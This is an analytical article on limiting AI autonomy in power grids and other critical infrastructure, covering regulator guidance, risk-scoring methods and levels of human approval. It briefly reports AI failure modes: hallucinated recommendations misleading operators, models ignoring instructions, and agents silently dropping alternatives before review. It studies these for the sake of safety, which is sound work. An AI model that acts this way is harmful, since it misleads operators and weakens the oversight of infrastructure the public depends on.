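# Human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure: keeping automation to low-stakes tasks and testing in simulation first

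## The rule and the control room it is meant for

Power grids, waterworks, railways and gas networks run on operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment such as breakers, valves and generators. The companies that provide these services are now adding AI systems, meaning software built on machine learning, including language models and the agents that use them. Many follow a three-part rule: the AI may act alone only on repetitive or low-stakes tasks, it must pass tests in simulation before it touches the real system, and people stay in charge during emergencies.

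The closest thing to an official text of the rule is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued with eight partner agencies. But grid companies' practice shows more clearly what each part of the rule requires.

California ISO runs most of California's high-voltage grid and also oversees reliability for much of the western United States. Owners of power plants and lines have to ask it before they take equipment out of service. More than 500 new requests for generators and 200 for transmission equipment arrive every day, and reviewing them takes about 40 hours of analysts' time. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026) describes a set of AI agents that now goes through the next day's 500-odd requests in under eight minutes each night. The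 agents check the modelling and the market impact, compare each request with past ones and flag anomalies. Khuhro works for OATI, which sells the software, so this is the supplier's account. The software runs each night without human direction, but reviewers read its report in the morning and decide themselves whether to approve the outages.

In the same project, OATI's engineers wrote synthetic test cases, and California ISO's operators then tested each of four agents separately before the agents were combined, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. The concern was hallucination, meaning plausible but false output. Made-up outage requests are suitable for testing a tool that writes reports, but a tool that opened breakers would need to be tested on a simulated grid that responds to its actions.

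In an emergency, such as a storm that knocks out several lines, hundreds of alarms can go off within minutes. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US non-profit that works with utilities, has built an assistant that lets an operator ask in plain English which alarms matter. EPRI (2026) lists "basic suggested actions" among the assistant's newest features. Switching stays with the operator in EPRI's plan for future control rooms, which Khuhro also reports. The plan keeps a human in the loop for emergency action and restoration, and the operator keeps manual control.

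### What happens in a grid control room

A control room operator is the trained person on shift who watches the grid and orders or carries out changes to it. The first half of the job is matching generation to consumption from second to second, because wires store almost no energy. A mismatch changes the frequency of the alternating current, which is normally 60 cycles a second in North America and 50 in Europe. When there is too little generation, the spinning machines slow down and the frequency falls. If it falls far enough, automatic devices start to disconnect customers. Software corrects small errors every few seconds, while operators handle larger ones by scheduling plants ahead of time and calling on reserves.

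The other half is keeping lines and voltages within limits. A line heats up as it carries more current, which makes it stretch and sag towards whatever is under it. This is one reason tree clearance is among the mandatory rules described in *Reliability Explainer* from FERC, the US federal energy regulator. Voltage has to stay within a band of a few percent, or it harms equipment and can make the grid unstable.

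Operators see all this through telemetry. Instruments in substations send readings every few seconds to the energy management system, the main software of the control room. Some readings are missing or wrong, so the software first works out which set of voltages across the grid fits the whole body of readings best. From there it can run a power-flow calculation, which gives the voltages and line loadings that follow from a given state of the grid. At every node $i$ the power that enters must equal the power that leaves along the lines:

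$$P_i = V_i \sum_j V_j \left( G_{ij}\cos\theta_{ij} + B_{ij}\sin\theta_{ij} \right)$$

Here $P_i$ is the net power fed in at the node, $V$ is voltage, $\theta_{ij}$ is the difference in phase angle between two nodes, and $G$ and $B$ describe the lines between them. A second set of equations covers reactive power, which governs voltage. No formula solves the whole set directly, so the software starts from a guess and corrects it until power balances at every node.

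Power divides among parallel high-voltage lines approximately in inverse proportion to their reactance, which is roughly their resistance to alternating current. Suppose 300 megawatts flow from one city to another over a northern and a southern line, and the northern line has half the reactance. The northern line then carries 200 megawatts and the southern one 100, a split determined by physics rather than by an operator. If each line can carry 250 megawatts, both appear to be within their limits.

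But this breaks the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within limits after the loss of any single major component. If the northern line fails, all 300 megawatts move to the southern one, which is then 50 over its limit and may trip too, which is how blackouts spread. So the operator has to act before anything fails, for instance by running a plant in the receiving city harder and one in the sending city less until the transfer drops to 250 megawatts. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) calls the unexpected failure of a component such as a generator, line or breaker a "contingency". The energy management system repeatedly runs a power-flow calculation for each contingency on a long list. California ISO's *Control center modernization is enhancing reliability* singles out fires and extreme weather as the times when the company's engineers most need this analysis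 to find the dangerous cases quickly.

Grid operators already simulate their actions before taking them. Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, describe the routine at RTE, the French transmission company where they work. An operator who expects a problem thinks of possible remedies, mostly from experience. They can reconnect lines to reroute power, change what some plants produce, use batteries, or limit consumption by a few percent. The operator enters a remedy by hand in a simulation tool, checks the result, and tries another if it fails. Forecasts in five-minute steps cover the next few hours. Operators also have to consider timing, because switching a line is quick but starting a power plant can take hours.

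Requiring AI to be tested in simulation first extends a check that operators have long applied to their own actions. The check is harder for AI. An operator simulates one action on the grid in its current state, minutes before taking it, but whoever tests an AI system has to judge in advance how it will behave in thousands of situations, including some that nobody has thought of.

### Relays, forecasts, language models and agents

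The rule restricts software that learns its behaviour from data, because no one can tell in advance what such software will do with an input unlike those it learned from. It cannot ban every machine that acts alone, because grids are full of conventional automation, which follows fixed rules that one engineer wrote and another can read. A protective relay, for example, measures the current on a line and opens a breaker when the current passes a set threshold. It does this within a fraction of a second and without anyone's approval. Few jobs on a grid are more critical, and a person asked to approve each action would respond too late.

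The CISA-led guidance defines AI loosely enough to include some rule-based control logic, but it focuses on machine learning, language models and agents on the grounds that these raise harder safety and security problems.

The machine-learning systems with the longest record in infrastructure are predictors. They take in numbers and put out a number or a label, such as tomorrow's demand, the wind power expected at noon, or whether a transformer is likely to fail. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, covers this kind of forecasting as well as tools that give ERCOT's operators recommendations in real time. Predictors can be wrong, and they tend to get worse as conditions move away from their training data, which engineers call model drift. But staff can measure the error by comparing yesterday's forecast with what happened.

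Language models take in text and produce text. CISA and its partners point out that developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. Researchers at NREL, the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, called their eGridGPT project the first research effort to apply such models to decisions in the grid control room. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides from the laboratory under its new name, NLR, pairs the model's recommendations with a digital twin, a simulation that uses live data to stay in step with the real system. The pairing makes sense given the weaknesses that Alex Anderson of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory described to the panel Khuhro reports on. He said language models know a lot about power systems in general but have a weak grasp of formal grid models. They invent classes of data that do not exist and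 sometimes ignore instructions, for example by answering in the wrong query language.

An agent puts a language model in a loop. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, break the loop into four steps: the agent observes its surroundings, reasons about what to do, acts by issuing a command or using a software tool, and updates its memory before starting again. Unlike conventional automation, which follows steps that someone wrote, an agent can put together its own sequence of actions.

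Some of the uses are less alarming than that sounds. EPRI's planning assistant, Raphson, helps engineers who study the grid outside the control room. The engineer states an objective, and the assistant drafts a scope of work and waits for approval. A group of agents then sets up batches of simulations, repairs simple faults in the models and writes the report. These agents change files and don't operate breakers. Anderson's group at Pacific Northwest has designed agents that come closer to operations. They look for overloads and voltage problems, work out a remedy, and re-run the contingency analysis with the remedy in place. The agents use a traditional power-flow solver for the physics calculations.

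For oversight, the type of software matters less than what its output is connected to. In advisory use, the AI informs or recommends, and a person decides and acts. In active control, the AI changes equipment or settings itself, with or without prior human approval. "Human in the loop" means that the AI must have this approval before it acts.

### Where the rule is written down

The nine agencies published their guidance on 3 December 2025. They are CISA, the National Security Agency's AI Security Center, the FBI, and the national cybersecurity authorities of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. None of them is an electricity regulator. The guidance covers every kind of operational technology (OT), from dams to wastewater plants.

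The agencies' guidance never sets out the three parts together as one rule. In a list of measures for fitting AI into existing equipment, the agencies advise owners to "limit active control" of OT by AI without a human in the loop, citing safety and delays in response, but they don't advise forbidding it. Their strongest statement, in a table of risks, is that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT. They define safety narrowly as physical safety, meaning freedom from conditions that injure people or damage property or the environment. That definition covers a choice about which line to cut during a fire, but not a choice between two equally harmless ways to schedule maintenance.

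They want owners to test an AI first on infrastructure built for testing, and to move it into live operation only after enough testing elsewhere. They are less direct about emergencies. They write that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, that oversight keeps people in practice for an emergency, and that every AI-enabled process needs a way to revert to traditional automation or manual work.

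The part about low-stakes tasks has the least support in the text. The agencies accept that language models and agents can automate routine work, but they don't list the tasks an AI may do alone or explain how to choose them. The summaries also differ on how far the human's role extends. In its announcement of the guidance, NSA (2025) calls for a human in the loop for critical decisions, while the advice to limit active control covers trivial adjustments as well as serious ones. The worked example, a model that predicts generator failures, shows how easily a task can look harmless. The only risk it lists is that staff replace equipment too early, though a model that misses a coming failure would do more damage.

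The agencies state that all actions under the document are voluntary. American grid companies must, however, follow separate reliability rules. According to FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024), Section 215 of the Federal Power Act gives FERC, the federal regulator, authority over the reliability of the bulk grid. The reliability standards that NERC enforces become mandatory once FERC approves them.

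NERC also published a white paper in November 2024 on AI in real-time grid operations, which said the operator should have the final input. This too is advice, because a white paper is not a standard, though it comes from the body whose standards grid companies have to follow. The paper dealt only with narrow AI, meaning systems built for one defined job, such as forecasting. With a forecast, the final input is clearly the operator's decision about what to do in response. An agent, however, makes many small choices before anyone sees a result, including which data to pull, which cases to simulate and which remedies to drop. The operator can still reject the agent's proposal at the end, but may not see the alternatives it dropped. In 2024 this was a research question. California ISO now has such agents in production, although it promised in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*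 that operators would "retain final decision authority".

### The reasons for the rule and the main one against it

Supporters of the rule argue first that AI is unreliable. CISA and its partners doubt that AI is dependable enough to make critical decisions on its own in industrial settings, and they warn that a hallucinated answer can mislead the person who is supposed to be the safeguard. Anderson's list of language-model failures supports the same concern, and it carries some weight because Anderson builds these systems. But Khuhro's report of the panel gives no error rates for the agents or for the people whose work they take over.

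Opacity makes the errors harder to deal with. An engineer can look up the settings of a relay that misfires, but there may be no readable reason for a learned model's error, so the fault takes longer to find and an auditor has less evidence to review. Tools that explain a model's decisions exist, but the agencies call it an open question whether these tools are good enough for OT.

Speed is another concern. The agencies warn that when AI has active control, a problem can escalate before operators are aware of it. Al-Refai and colleagues add that an agent's mistakes can accumulate from one turn of the loop to the next and that some of its actions cannot be undone. This is serious on a grid, where one overloaded line shifts its power onto neighbouring lines. Speed also poses a problem for the rule, because people cannot stop a failure that happens too fast for them to notice. The argument therefore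 supports keeping AI away from the controls much better than it supports having someone watch.

Better software would weaken the other three reasons, but not accountability. In 2020, Marot and colleagues considered a fully autonomous grid and rejected it because a system this critical needs coordination, responsibility, accountability and explanation, which they thought only humans could reasonably provide. Language models can now produce explanations of a sort, but a machine still cannot be held accountable for a blackout by a regulator or a court.

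The main argument against the rule is that grids are becoming too complex for people to run unaided. Wind and solar output shifts with the weather, households both use and produce power, and new lines are slow to build, so operators work closer to the grid's limits. Marot and colleagues expect operators to have to consider 100 to 1,000 times as much data. They conclude that supervising everything on dozens of screens, as operators do now, can no longer scale. Remedies that an operator learned over years may stop working as power flows change. They aim to use the grid's flexibility at least twice as much as today, which means making more decisions that depend more on one another.

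Many grid engineers share this view. In 2022, CIGRE, the international association for power systems, set up a working group on machine learning in grid operation, whose concerns include data overload and the mental load on operators. Jones, Stewart and colleagues (2026) write in *Cognito Framework Workbook*, a guide from Idaho National Laboratory, that grids now demand faster decisions than traditional approaches were designed to deliver. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission funds AI tools to support operators in real time. But a need for help does not prove that AI provides it. Jones and colleagues also cite figures from across industries in which 95% of organizations see little or no measurable return on their AI spending.

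Marot and colleagues see complexity as a reason to give the operator an assistant that sorts, warns and recommends, rather than to automate the decision. That works as long as the operator has time to judge what the assistant proposes. At California ISO, 40 hours for about 700 new requests came to about three and a half minutes each, while the agents need about a second. If the software produces more proposals and the number of reviewers stays the same, either approvals will delay the work or each proposal will get less thought.

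## Deciding which tasks are too critical to automate

A company that wants to limit AI to low-stakes work first has to decide which work qualifies. CISA and its partners leave this decision open. The workbook by Jones and colleagues, published in February 2026 for utilities of every size, contains a full procedure for making it. A team drawn from operations, IT, security and legal staff picks a problem, finds the matching use of AI in a catalogue of 25, and notes the consequence level listed there. The team then scores what a failure would do at its own company. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *AI Readiness Framework Assessment Tool*, the web version of the workbook, the catalogue level describes the application's inherent risk, while the later steps assess the risk at the company that wants to use it.

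### Four tiers of consequence

The catalogue has four levels: Low, Moderate, High and Highest. Predictive maintenance, in which software estimates when a transformer or breaker will fail, is Low. Jones and colleagues reason that a bad prediction leads to little more than wasted or late maintenance. Planning runs over weeks or months, engineers review the plan before anyone schedules work, and routine inspections continue whatever the software predicts. Forecasting demand and renewable output is Moderate. A poor forecast means that the company starts the wrong plants or holds the wrong reserves, which costs money. But the forecast itself does not operate equipment, and people have between a few hours and a day to correct it.

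Fault location, in which software works out where on a line a short circuit has happened, is in the High tier. A wrong answer sends the repair crew to the wrong place and lengthens the outage. In areas prone to wildfires, it can also delay the decision to switch off a dangerous line. Autonomous grid control is in the Highest tier because the AI changes protection settings and reroutes power by itself within milliseconds or seconds, and nobody can check a decision before it takes effect.

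Time for human review accounts for most of the difference between these ratings. For example, switching sequences, the ordered lists of breakers to open and close, are rated Low under work-order planning because planners can review a sequence at length before anyone carries it out. They are rated High under outage management, and Jones and colleagues warn that a wrong sequence can damage equipment or endanger staff. A wrong sequence is just as dangerous on a planned job as in a storm, so the Low rating depends entirely on someone catching the mistake.

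However, a longer review helps only if the reviewer has some way of seeing the error. Studies of whether a new power plant can safely connect to the grid take months, yet the catalogue lists them as High. Engineers may approve a plant based on a flawed study and discover the overload only when the plant starts up.

Jones and colleagues don't forbid AI in any tier. For High and Highest uses, they recommend risk analysis and validation in proportion to the stakes. They class some High uses as "Ready Now", meaning several utilities already run them. One is software that coordinates and automatically dispatches thousands of home batteries, solar panels and car chargers. A company that confines AI to low-stakes tasks therefore has to decide for itself which uses to rule out, and will be stricter than part of the industry.

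### Scoring a task

After reading off the tier, the team rates the consequences of a failure in nine categories, from 0 for no impact to 5 for serious harm. A 1 means a problem that staff manage easily, and a 3 means one that needs a significant response. The total is a plain sum:

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{9} s_i, \qquad 0 \le s_i \le 5$$

A total of 0–15 is low risk, 16–30 is medium and 31–45 is high. Jones and colleagues require a deeper analysis only for medium and high totals. In that analysis, the team writes down which decisions the AI makes, when it has to stop and alert someone, how it could fail, and how anyone would notice the failure.

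The two sets of scores below are illustrations and do not come from the workbook. The first set is for an assistant that checks requests to take equipment out of service, much like the one at California ISO, with a reviewer who approves each request. The second is for software that switches transmission lines by itself.

| Category | Request checker | Line switcher | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
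| Loss of service | 1 | 5 | A reviewer stands between the checker and the grid; one wrong switching action can black out a city |
| Length of outage | 1 | 4 | Restoring a large area takes many hours |
| Safety | 1 | 5 | The switcher could energize a line that a crew is repairing |
| Damage to equipment | 1 | 4 | An overload can ruin a transformer |
| Privacy | 0 | 0 | Neither handles customers' data |
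| Loss of critical data | 1 | 1 | The original records stay in other systems |
| Cost | 2 | 4 | Needless delays waste crews' time; a blackout costs far more |
| Reliability statistics | 1 | 5 | Regulators track how often and how long customers lose power |
| Reputation | 1 | 4 | Few people notice a postponed repair |
| **Total** | **9 (low)** | **32 (high)** | |

The ranking is sensible, but the margin is uncomfortably small. Software that switches lines unsupervised is about as dangerous as anything in the catalogue, yet its score of 31 puts it in the high band by a single point. If a second team gave 3 instead of 4 for cost and reputation, the total would be 30, which is medium. Privacy and data loss have little to do with switching, so the other seven categories have to average about 4.4 to reach 31.

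### Where the score fails

A task that scores 5 for safety, 5 for loss of service, 5 for length of outage and 0 for everything else totals 15, so it counts as low risk. Each category adds at most 5 points, so a task must do harm in at least four categories to leave the low band and in at least seven to reach the high band.

This example is somewhat artificial, because a careful team would probably not leave the other six at zero. A long, widespread outage also worsens the reliability statistics, costs money and angers customers, and one point for each of those would raise the total to 18.

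The same arithmetic is more worrying when an error could kill someone but would affect few people. Suppose an app tells a field crew which of two lines is dead. A wrong answer could kill a worker without cutting power to any customer. A team might score the app 5 for safety, 4 for reputation, 3 for cost and 1 for equipment. The total of 13 would let the team skip the analysis of how anyone would notice the error. A death adds only 5 points for safety, while a blackout can add 15 across three overlapping categories: customers affected, minutes without power, and the reliability statistics that utilities calculate from those two figures. The catalogue also rates mobile tools for field crews as Low, on the grounds that experienced technicians check the equipment before they act.

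The simplest repair is to class any task with a safety rating of 5 as high risk, whatever its total score. The catalogue already works roughly this way. It classes wildfire detection as High because a missed fire can kill people, without combining that risk with a privacy score. However, a project team that knows a 5 will bring months of extra analysis has a reason to write 4. A 5 could also be applied too widely, since almost any task on a grid could conceivably hurt someone. The company would need a written definition of a 5, for instance that one wrong output, if followed, could kill or seriously injure someone before another safeguard stops it. Someone outside the project should assign the rating.

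The workbook may already contain part of another fix. Its scoring form gives a range of 0 to 45, but an earlier passage gives 9 to 45, which implies at least 1 point in every category. With that minimum, the task with three 5s would total 21 and the crew's app 18, and both would be medium. This is a crude improvement, because it adds points for harms that don't exist and still treats a death as equal to a loss of data.

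Teams could also check the total against the catalogue tier. The form has a space for both, but Jones and colleagues give no rule for cases where they disagree. Taking the stricter of the two would add no work and would stop a team from using a low total to avoid a High rating.

None of these changes restores the factor that most distinguishes the tiers, the ability to reason about the system. The catalogue builds on an earlier report from the same laboratory, *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), which also used nine criteria. One of them was this ability, covering the system's complexity and the timescale involved. The 2026 score drops that criterion and splits the size and length of an outage into two categories. Adding it back as a tenth category would help only a little, since low scores elsewhere could outweigh it. It would work better as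 a condition that a task cannot be low risk, whatever its total score, if nobody can check an output before it takes effect.

### Four meanings of "non-critical"

People call a task non-critical when it is repetitive, can do little harm, can be undone, or leaves time for review. Sorting maintenance requests seems to have all four properties, which makes it easy to assume that any task with one of them has the others.

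Repetition is the weakest reason to let an AI work unsupervised. It lets staff measure the error rate quickly, but it also multiplies the errors. At 500 requests a day, software that gets one in a thousand wrong makes a mistake every other day on average. Repetitive tasks can also be critical, as with the protective relays on the grid, which do some of its most repetitive and most critical work. The common rule of automating "repetitive or low-stakes" tasks is therefore too broad, because it lets a task qualify for being repetitive even when the stakes are high.

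Whether someone can undo an action depends on how quickly the harm follows. Jones and colleagues rate AI bidding in electricity markets as Moderate partly because traders can correct a bad bid in the next trading interval, though they lose some money. An operator can also close a breaker that software opened by mistake, perhaps within a minute. But if the software closed a breaker onto a line that people were repairing, reopening it would not help them.

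There may be no time for review even when each action is harmless. The software that holds the grid's frequency steady makes small, reversible corrections every few seconds, too many for anyone to approve one by one. The new-plant studies, by contrast, leave plenty of time for review, but the consequences are serious and hard to reverse once the plant is built.

A more useful definition counts a task as critical if its failure could injure people, damage equipment or cut off supply before anyone can correct it. To correct an error in time, someone has to notice it, know what to do and have the means to do it. European law has a separate test, whether a system is a "safety component", which may give a different answer.

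It makes sense to begin with the harm a wrong output would cause if nobody noticed it. If that harm is minor, the AI can work alone. If it is serious, the team needs to know how long the harm would take to arrive, what independent sign would reveal the error, and whether anyone could reverse the action in time. How often the task recurs matters mainly because it determines how much evidence the company can collect.

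### Routine tasks that critical ones depend on

This test is hard to apply because a critical task may depend on a routine one. Stewart and colleagues caution that a use rated moderate in one system may deserve a high rating in another, depending on how much people rely on it.

Demand forecasting is a good example. Suppose a company expects demand of 30,000 megawatts and holds 1,500 in reserve. Demand exceeds the forecast by 1,200 megawatts, and then a 1,000-megawatt plant fails, leaving the company 700 megawatts short. On a mild day it can buy power from a neighbour or start another plant, and the mistake costs only money. Jones and colleagues have this outcome in mind when they rate forecasting as Moderate. On a freezing night, when every plant is already running and the neighbours are short too, operators have to disconnect customers. Stewart and colleagues list reserve margin failures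 among the results of bad forecasts. They also point out that data centres' demand follows computing work rather than the weather or the time of day, so forecasts based on older patterns may be wrong more often.

An alarm filter only ranks or hides messages, but if it hides the alarm that matters, the operator doesn't know there is a decision to make. Requiring human approval offers no protection because there is no proposal to approve. CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely too much on AI can miss safety-critical information when the AI misses it, and that false alarms can distract operators and lead to further mistakes. Jones and colleagues rate AI monitoring of local grids as Low because conventional alarms and human watchers would still catch what it missed. A filter on top of the conventional alarms removes part of that backup, so the same reasoning cannot justify rating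 the filter Low.

The assistant that checks maintenance requests has a similar weakness. Say three lines supply a city, and two crews ask to take different lines out of service on the same day. Either request is harmless alone, but together they leave the city on one line, and a single failure would black out the city. If the assistant misses the conflict, the reviewer sees two requests with no problem flagged. The contingency analysis in the control room will probably reveal the problem the next day. By then a crew may have taken a line apart, and putting it back could take hours.

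If we assume that the reviewer misses the conflict too, the assistant deserves higher scores. A fair set might be 4 for loss of service, 3 each for length of outage, cost, reliability statistics and reputation, 2 each for safety and equipment, and 1 for data loss. The total rises from 9 to 21, which is medium. The 12 extra points come entirely from assuming that the human check fails. Jones and colleagues don't tell teams which assumption to make, but the pessimistic one is safer because people tend to check less once a tool has a good record.

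To find such dependencies, CISA and its partners advise owners to keep an inventory of AI components and the other components that rely on them. The inventory should also include the people who rely on them. A team can follow each output until it reaches either a device that acts on it or a person who has no other source for that information. Unless the output is independently checked along the way, the routine task should be put in the same class as the most critical task that depends on it.

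The right rating for a task can also change while the software stays the same. Several Low ratings in the catalogue assume that older safeguards remain in place. Monitoring of equipment health, for example, is rated Low because periodic inspections continue whatever the AI reports. If a manager cuts those inspections to save money after two years of good results, the rating is no longer correct. Stewart and colleagues note that with fewer manual checks, hidden faults can go unnoticed until they become critical. An audit of utilities' AI use in New York found risk in a "growing dependency", according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the assessment periodically, such as yearly or when a new use comes up. Companies should also repeat it whenever they retire a safeguard that the rating relied on.

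### Language-model advice during complex events

In the Highest tier, Jones and colleagues include an entry called "Fully Autonomous Control Systems". Most of it concerns small grids that separate from the main one without human oversight and software that restores power in milliseconds, but it begins with language models that recommend actions to control room operators during complex events. Jones and colleagues justify the rating by saying that critical decisions happen with no human oversight or approval. That reason applies to the autonomous grids but not to a recommendation that an operator can reject.

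There is a case for treating some AI recommendations as automated decisions. In a spreading blackout, an operator may have only a few minutes to deal with hundreds of alarms and a fluent suggestion from a model. If there is no time to check the suggestion, approval becomes a formality and the model has in effect made the decision. Idaho National Laboratory's announcement of *TAIGR*, its programme for testing AI on the grid, lists believable hallucinations and plausible but incorrect recommendations among the significant risks.

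An operator who has five minutes can run a power-flow calculation to see whether a suggested action would overload a line, but there is no time for that check when software moves breakers in milliseconds. Putting both in one class means that a company either shelves an advisory tool that might help or learns to ignore the class. The catalogue also labels the whole entry "Future State", meaning research with no significant use in operations. That label already looks outdated for advisory tools, given the suggested actions in EPRI's assistant and the federal money that Larson describes for real-time operator support.

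By the workbook's own definitions, this kind of advice belongs one tier lower, in the High tier, which covers applications that directly influence critical decisions but usually leave some time for review. A company could base the boundary on the number of minutes available. If reading a suggestion and simulating it takes three minutes, then advice on an event that leaves less time than that should count as control and fall under the strictest class. Even after a simulation, the operator still has to check with field staff that no one is working on the line, because a power-flow calculation can show that closing a line would relieve an overload but not whether a crew is there.

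### The cost of not automating

All of these methods assess the consequences of AI failure. Critics of caution reply that the methods leave out the consequences of not using AI. Stewart and colleagues argue that inaction is not neutral. Using the same criteria they apply to AI failures, they rate the consequences of going without AI as High for fault detection, Moderate for outage management and autonomous grid control, and Low for predictive maintenance.

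Jones and colleagues' strongest case for automation is fault detection. After a big storm, a utility may have hundreds of faults at once, and manual methods may not keep up. When a live line falls on dry grass, every second of delay raises the chance of a fire, so a tool that waits for approval may be useless. Switching everything off at the first doubt is not a solution, as Jones and colleagues recognize, because needless shutoffs endanger people who depend on electrical medical equipment.

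A score based only on failures can also lead a company to reject a useful tool. Suppose crews now take three hours on average to find a fault. With a new tool, they find it in one hour nine times out of ten. The tenth time, they lose an hour to the tool's wrong answer and then search for the usual three. The average falls to 1.3 hours, although the bad case rises to 4. A team that rates only the consequences of a wrong answer will consider only the 4 hours. The workbook has a "Risk of Status Quo" section, in which the team describes today's problems and whether they will get worse. But the section is optional and unscored, so a company can turn down a tool without recording how well its staff do the job now.

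These are good reasons to consider the harm caused by waiting, but the evidence for that harm is limited. The ratings by Stewart and colleagues are qualitative judgements, not based on outage figures. They rate predictive maintenance as Low even though they warn of catastrophic failures in the same entry. They also compare AI largely with manual work, when the realistic alternative is often conventional automation. CISA and its partners tell owners to consider first whether an established capability would meet the need. For example, a relay with more sensitive settings can cut power to a fallen line in a fraction of a second, though it will also trip more often for harmless faults.

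The same ratings support caution where the stakes are greatest. For autonomous grid control, Stewart and colleagues rate the consequences of an AI failure at the top of their scale, but the consequences of doing without AI only as Moderate. For faults, both ratings are high, so it is sensible to have the AI find the fault and a person decide what to switch. Stewart and colleagues similarly say that AI can send outage texts to customers by itself but needs human supervision to control a transmission breaker.

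Companies should make the status-quo section compulsory for High and Highest uses and score current practice in the same nine categories. For fault location, a utility would need to know how long crews take to find faults today and how often they go to the wrong place first. It can work out both from its own outage records before it buys anything.

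## Setting what the AI may do on its own

A utility has to decide how to divide every task it has sorted between AI and people. For example, AI can find faults while a person decides what to switch. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) supplies much of the vocabulary for describing these divisions. It breaks a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and each stage can be automated to a different degree.

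When a power line is overloaded, for instance, instruments collect the readings automatically, and software works out which further failures would make things worse. The operator picks a remedy, and software can then open and close the breakers in the right order. This control room automates nearly everything except the choice of remedy, so an auditor would learn very little from a single label such as "partly autonomous."

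Parasuraman and colleagues use a ten-level scale to set how much a computer may do on its own. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and by level 4 it suggests a single option. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves. At level 6 it goes ahead unless a person vetoes it within a set time, and at level 10 it acts without regard to people. A designer choosing a level first considers how it would affect the operator's workload, awareness and skills, and then how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be. For air traffic control, Parasuraman and colleagues accepted highly automated decisions only where the risk was low.

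Scales like this are better at describing a design than predicting how operators will use it. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study human factors in process control, found that such models had predicted little in twenty years of realistic simulator studies. They agree with another researcher, David Kaber, that results depend on more than how people process information. Assigning a level is still a good way to record what the software may do, but it isn't evidence that the operator will cope.

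### Schemes written for infrastructure

NERC's 2024 white paper lists only three modes: decision support, co-pilot and active control. They are useful in a first conversation with a vendor, because someone soon has to say whether the product is connected to physical equipment. But "co-pilot" is also a marketing term, so a company that buys one still has to find out whether it waits for approval before each action.

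*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) focuses on how a person and an AI share the work in power grids, railways and air traffic. Under "AI-assisted full human control", the AI collects and sorts information and may suggest options, but the person carries out every action. Under "joint human-AI decision-making", both can observe, decide and act, so each has to keep track of what the other is doing. Even under "full AI-based control", the operator combines simple automated functions into a larger job, and must be able to take over those functions in fine detail if something fails.

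Practice is well behind the framework. GridOptions, one of the first AI decision tools in a transmission company's control room, offers only the assisted form. It looks up to 24 hours ahead for overloaded lines and shows operators several plans with the advantages and drawbacks of each. The idea is that an operator who sees only one recommendation can only accept or reject it, and may come to rely on it too much or too little. Leyli-abadi and colleagues want evidence that the tool is reliable, robust and explainable before anyone gives it more autonomy. It does not yet measure how uncertain its plans are.

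Nuclear regulators link autonomy to scrutiny. NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 2023, has five "notional" levels:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | The plant uses no AI |
| 1, Insight | Helps with optimization, guidance or business processes that would not affect safety, security or control of the plant |
| 2, Collaboration | Makes recommendations that could affect them, which a person vets and carries out |
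| 3, Operation | Decides and acts under human oversight |
| 4, Fully autonomous | Operates and adapts without relying on human oversight |

Reactor protection systems, which act at fixed limits much as a relay does, count as automation rather than autonomy.

These levels mix autonomy with consequence. Levels 1 and 2 differ in whether a mistake could affect safety, while levels 2 and 3 differ in whether a person acts. Software that reorganized the plant's office schedules on its own would therefore be classed as level 1, even though that level is supposed to describe people making decisions with a machine's help.

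*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), separates the seriousness of a failure from the AI's autonomy and plots them on the two axes of a chart. When a failure would be serious, the most important consideration is whether someone can verify the AI's output in reasonable time before it takes effect. There is time to check the work of an AI that helps design a safety system, but the check has to be thorough because an undiscovered error stays in the plant. There may be no time to check an AI that runs control or protection algorithms, so either it has to work properly or more robust equipment has to contain its failures.

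A use that starts in the harmless part of the chart can still cause trouble. The regulators describe an AI that analyses maintenance records for a plant's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, which shuts down the reactor and triggers the safety systems more often than intended. The regulators also accept that some AI failures are tolerable. For example, a machine that handles radioactive material inside a sealed box spares workers radiation exposure, and this benefit may outweigh a negligible risk that the machine damages the box.

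The three regulators say their paper is neither a requirement nor guidance. NRC still featured it in September 2026 on its page about AI in the nuclear industry, while NRC's newer strategy, from September 2025, covers the agency's own use of AI. Later texts may be hard to find by keyword because NRC's *Super Intelligence* page, following an executive order of September 2026, uses that phrase for the technologies it used to call AI.

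All of these schemes draw their main line between systems that wait for a person before acting and systems that don't. None of them requires the same level of autonomy across a whole product, so one system can advise on switching and adjust voltages by itself. The four stages help a company decide which part of a job to hand over, and the regulators' chart helps it decide how carefully to check the result. NERC's modes are the quickest to explain to a board. Leyli-abadi and colleagues are the most useful on how people take back control.

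### Approving an action or being able to stop it

A human in the loop has to approve each action, while a human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can stop it. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) treats this as the crucial distinction in oversight. The two arrangements are adjacent on the ten-level scale, at levels 5 and 6, but if the operator is busy on the phone, a level 5 system waits for approval while a level 6 system goes ahead.

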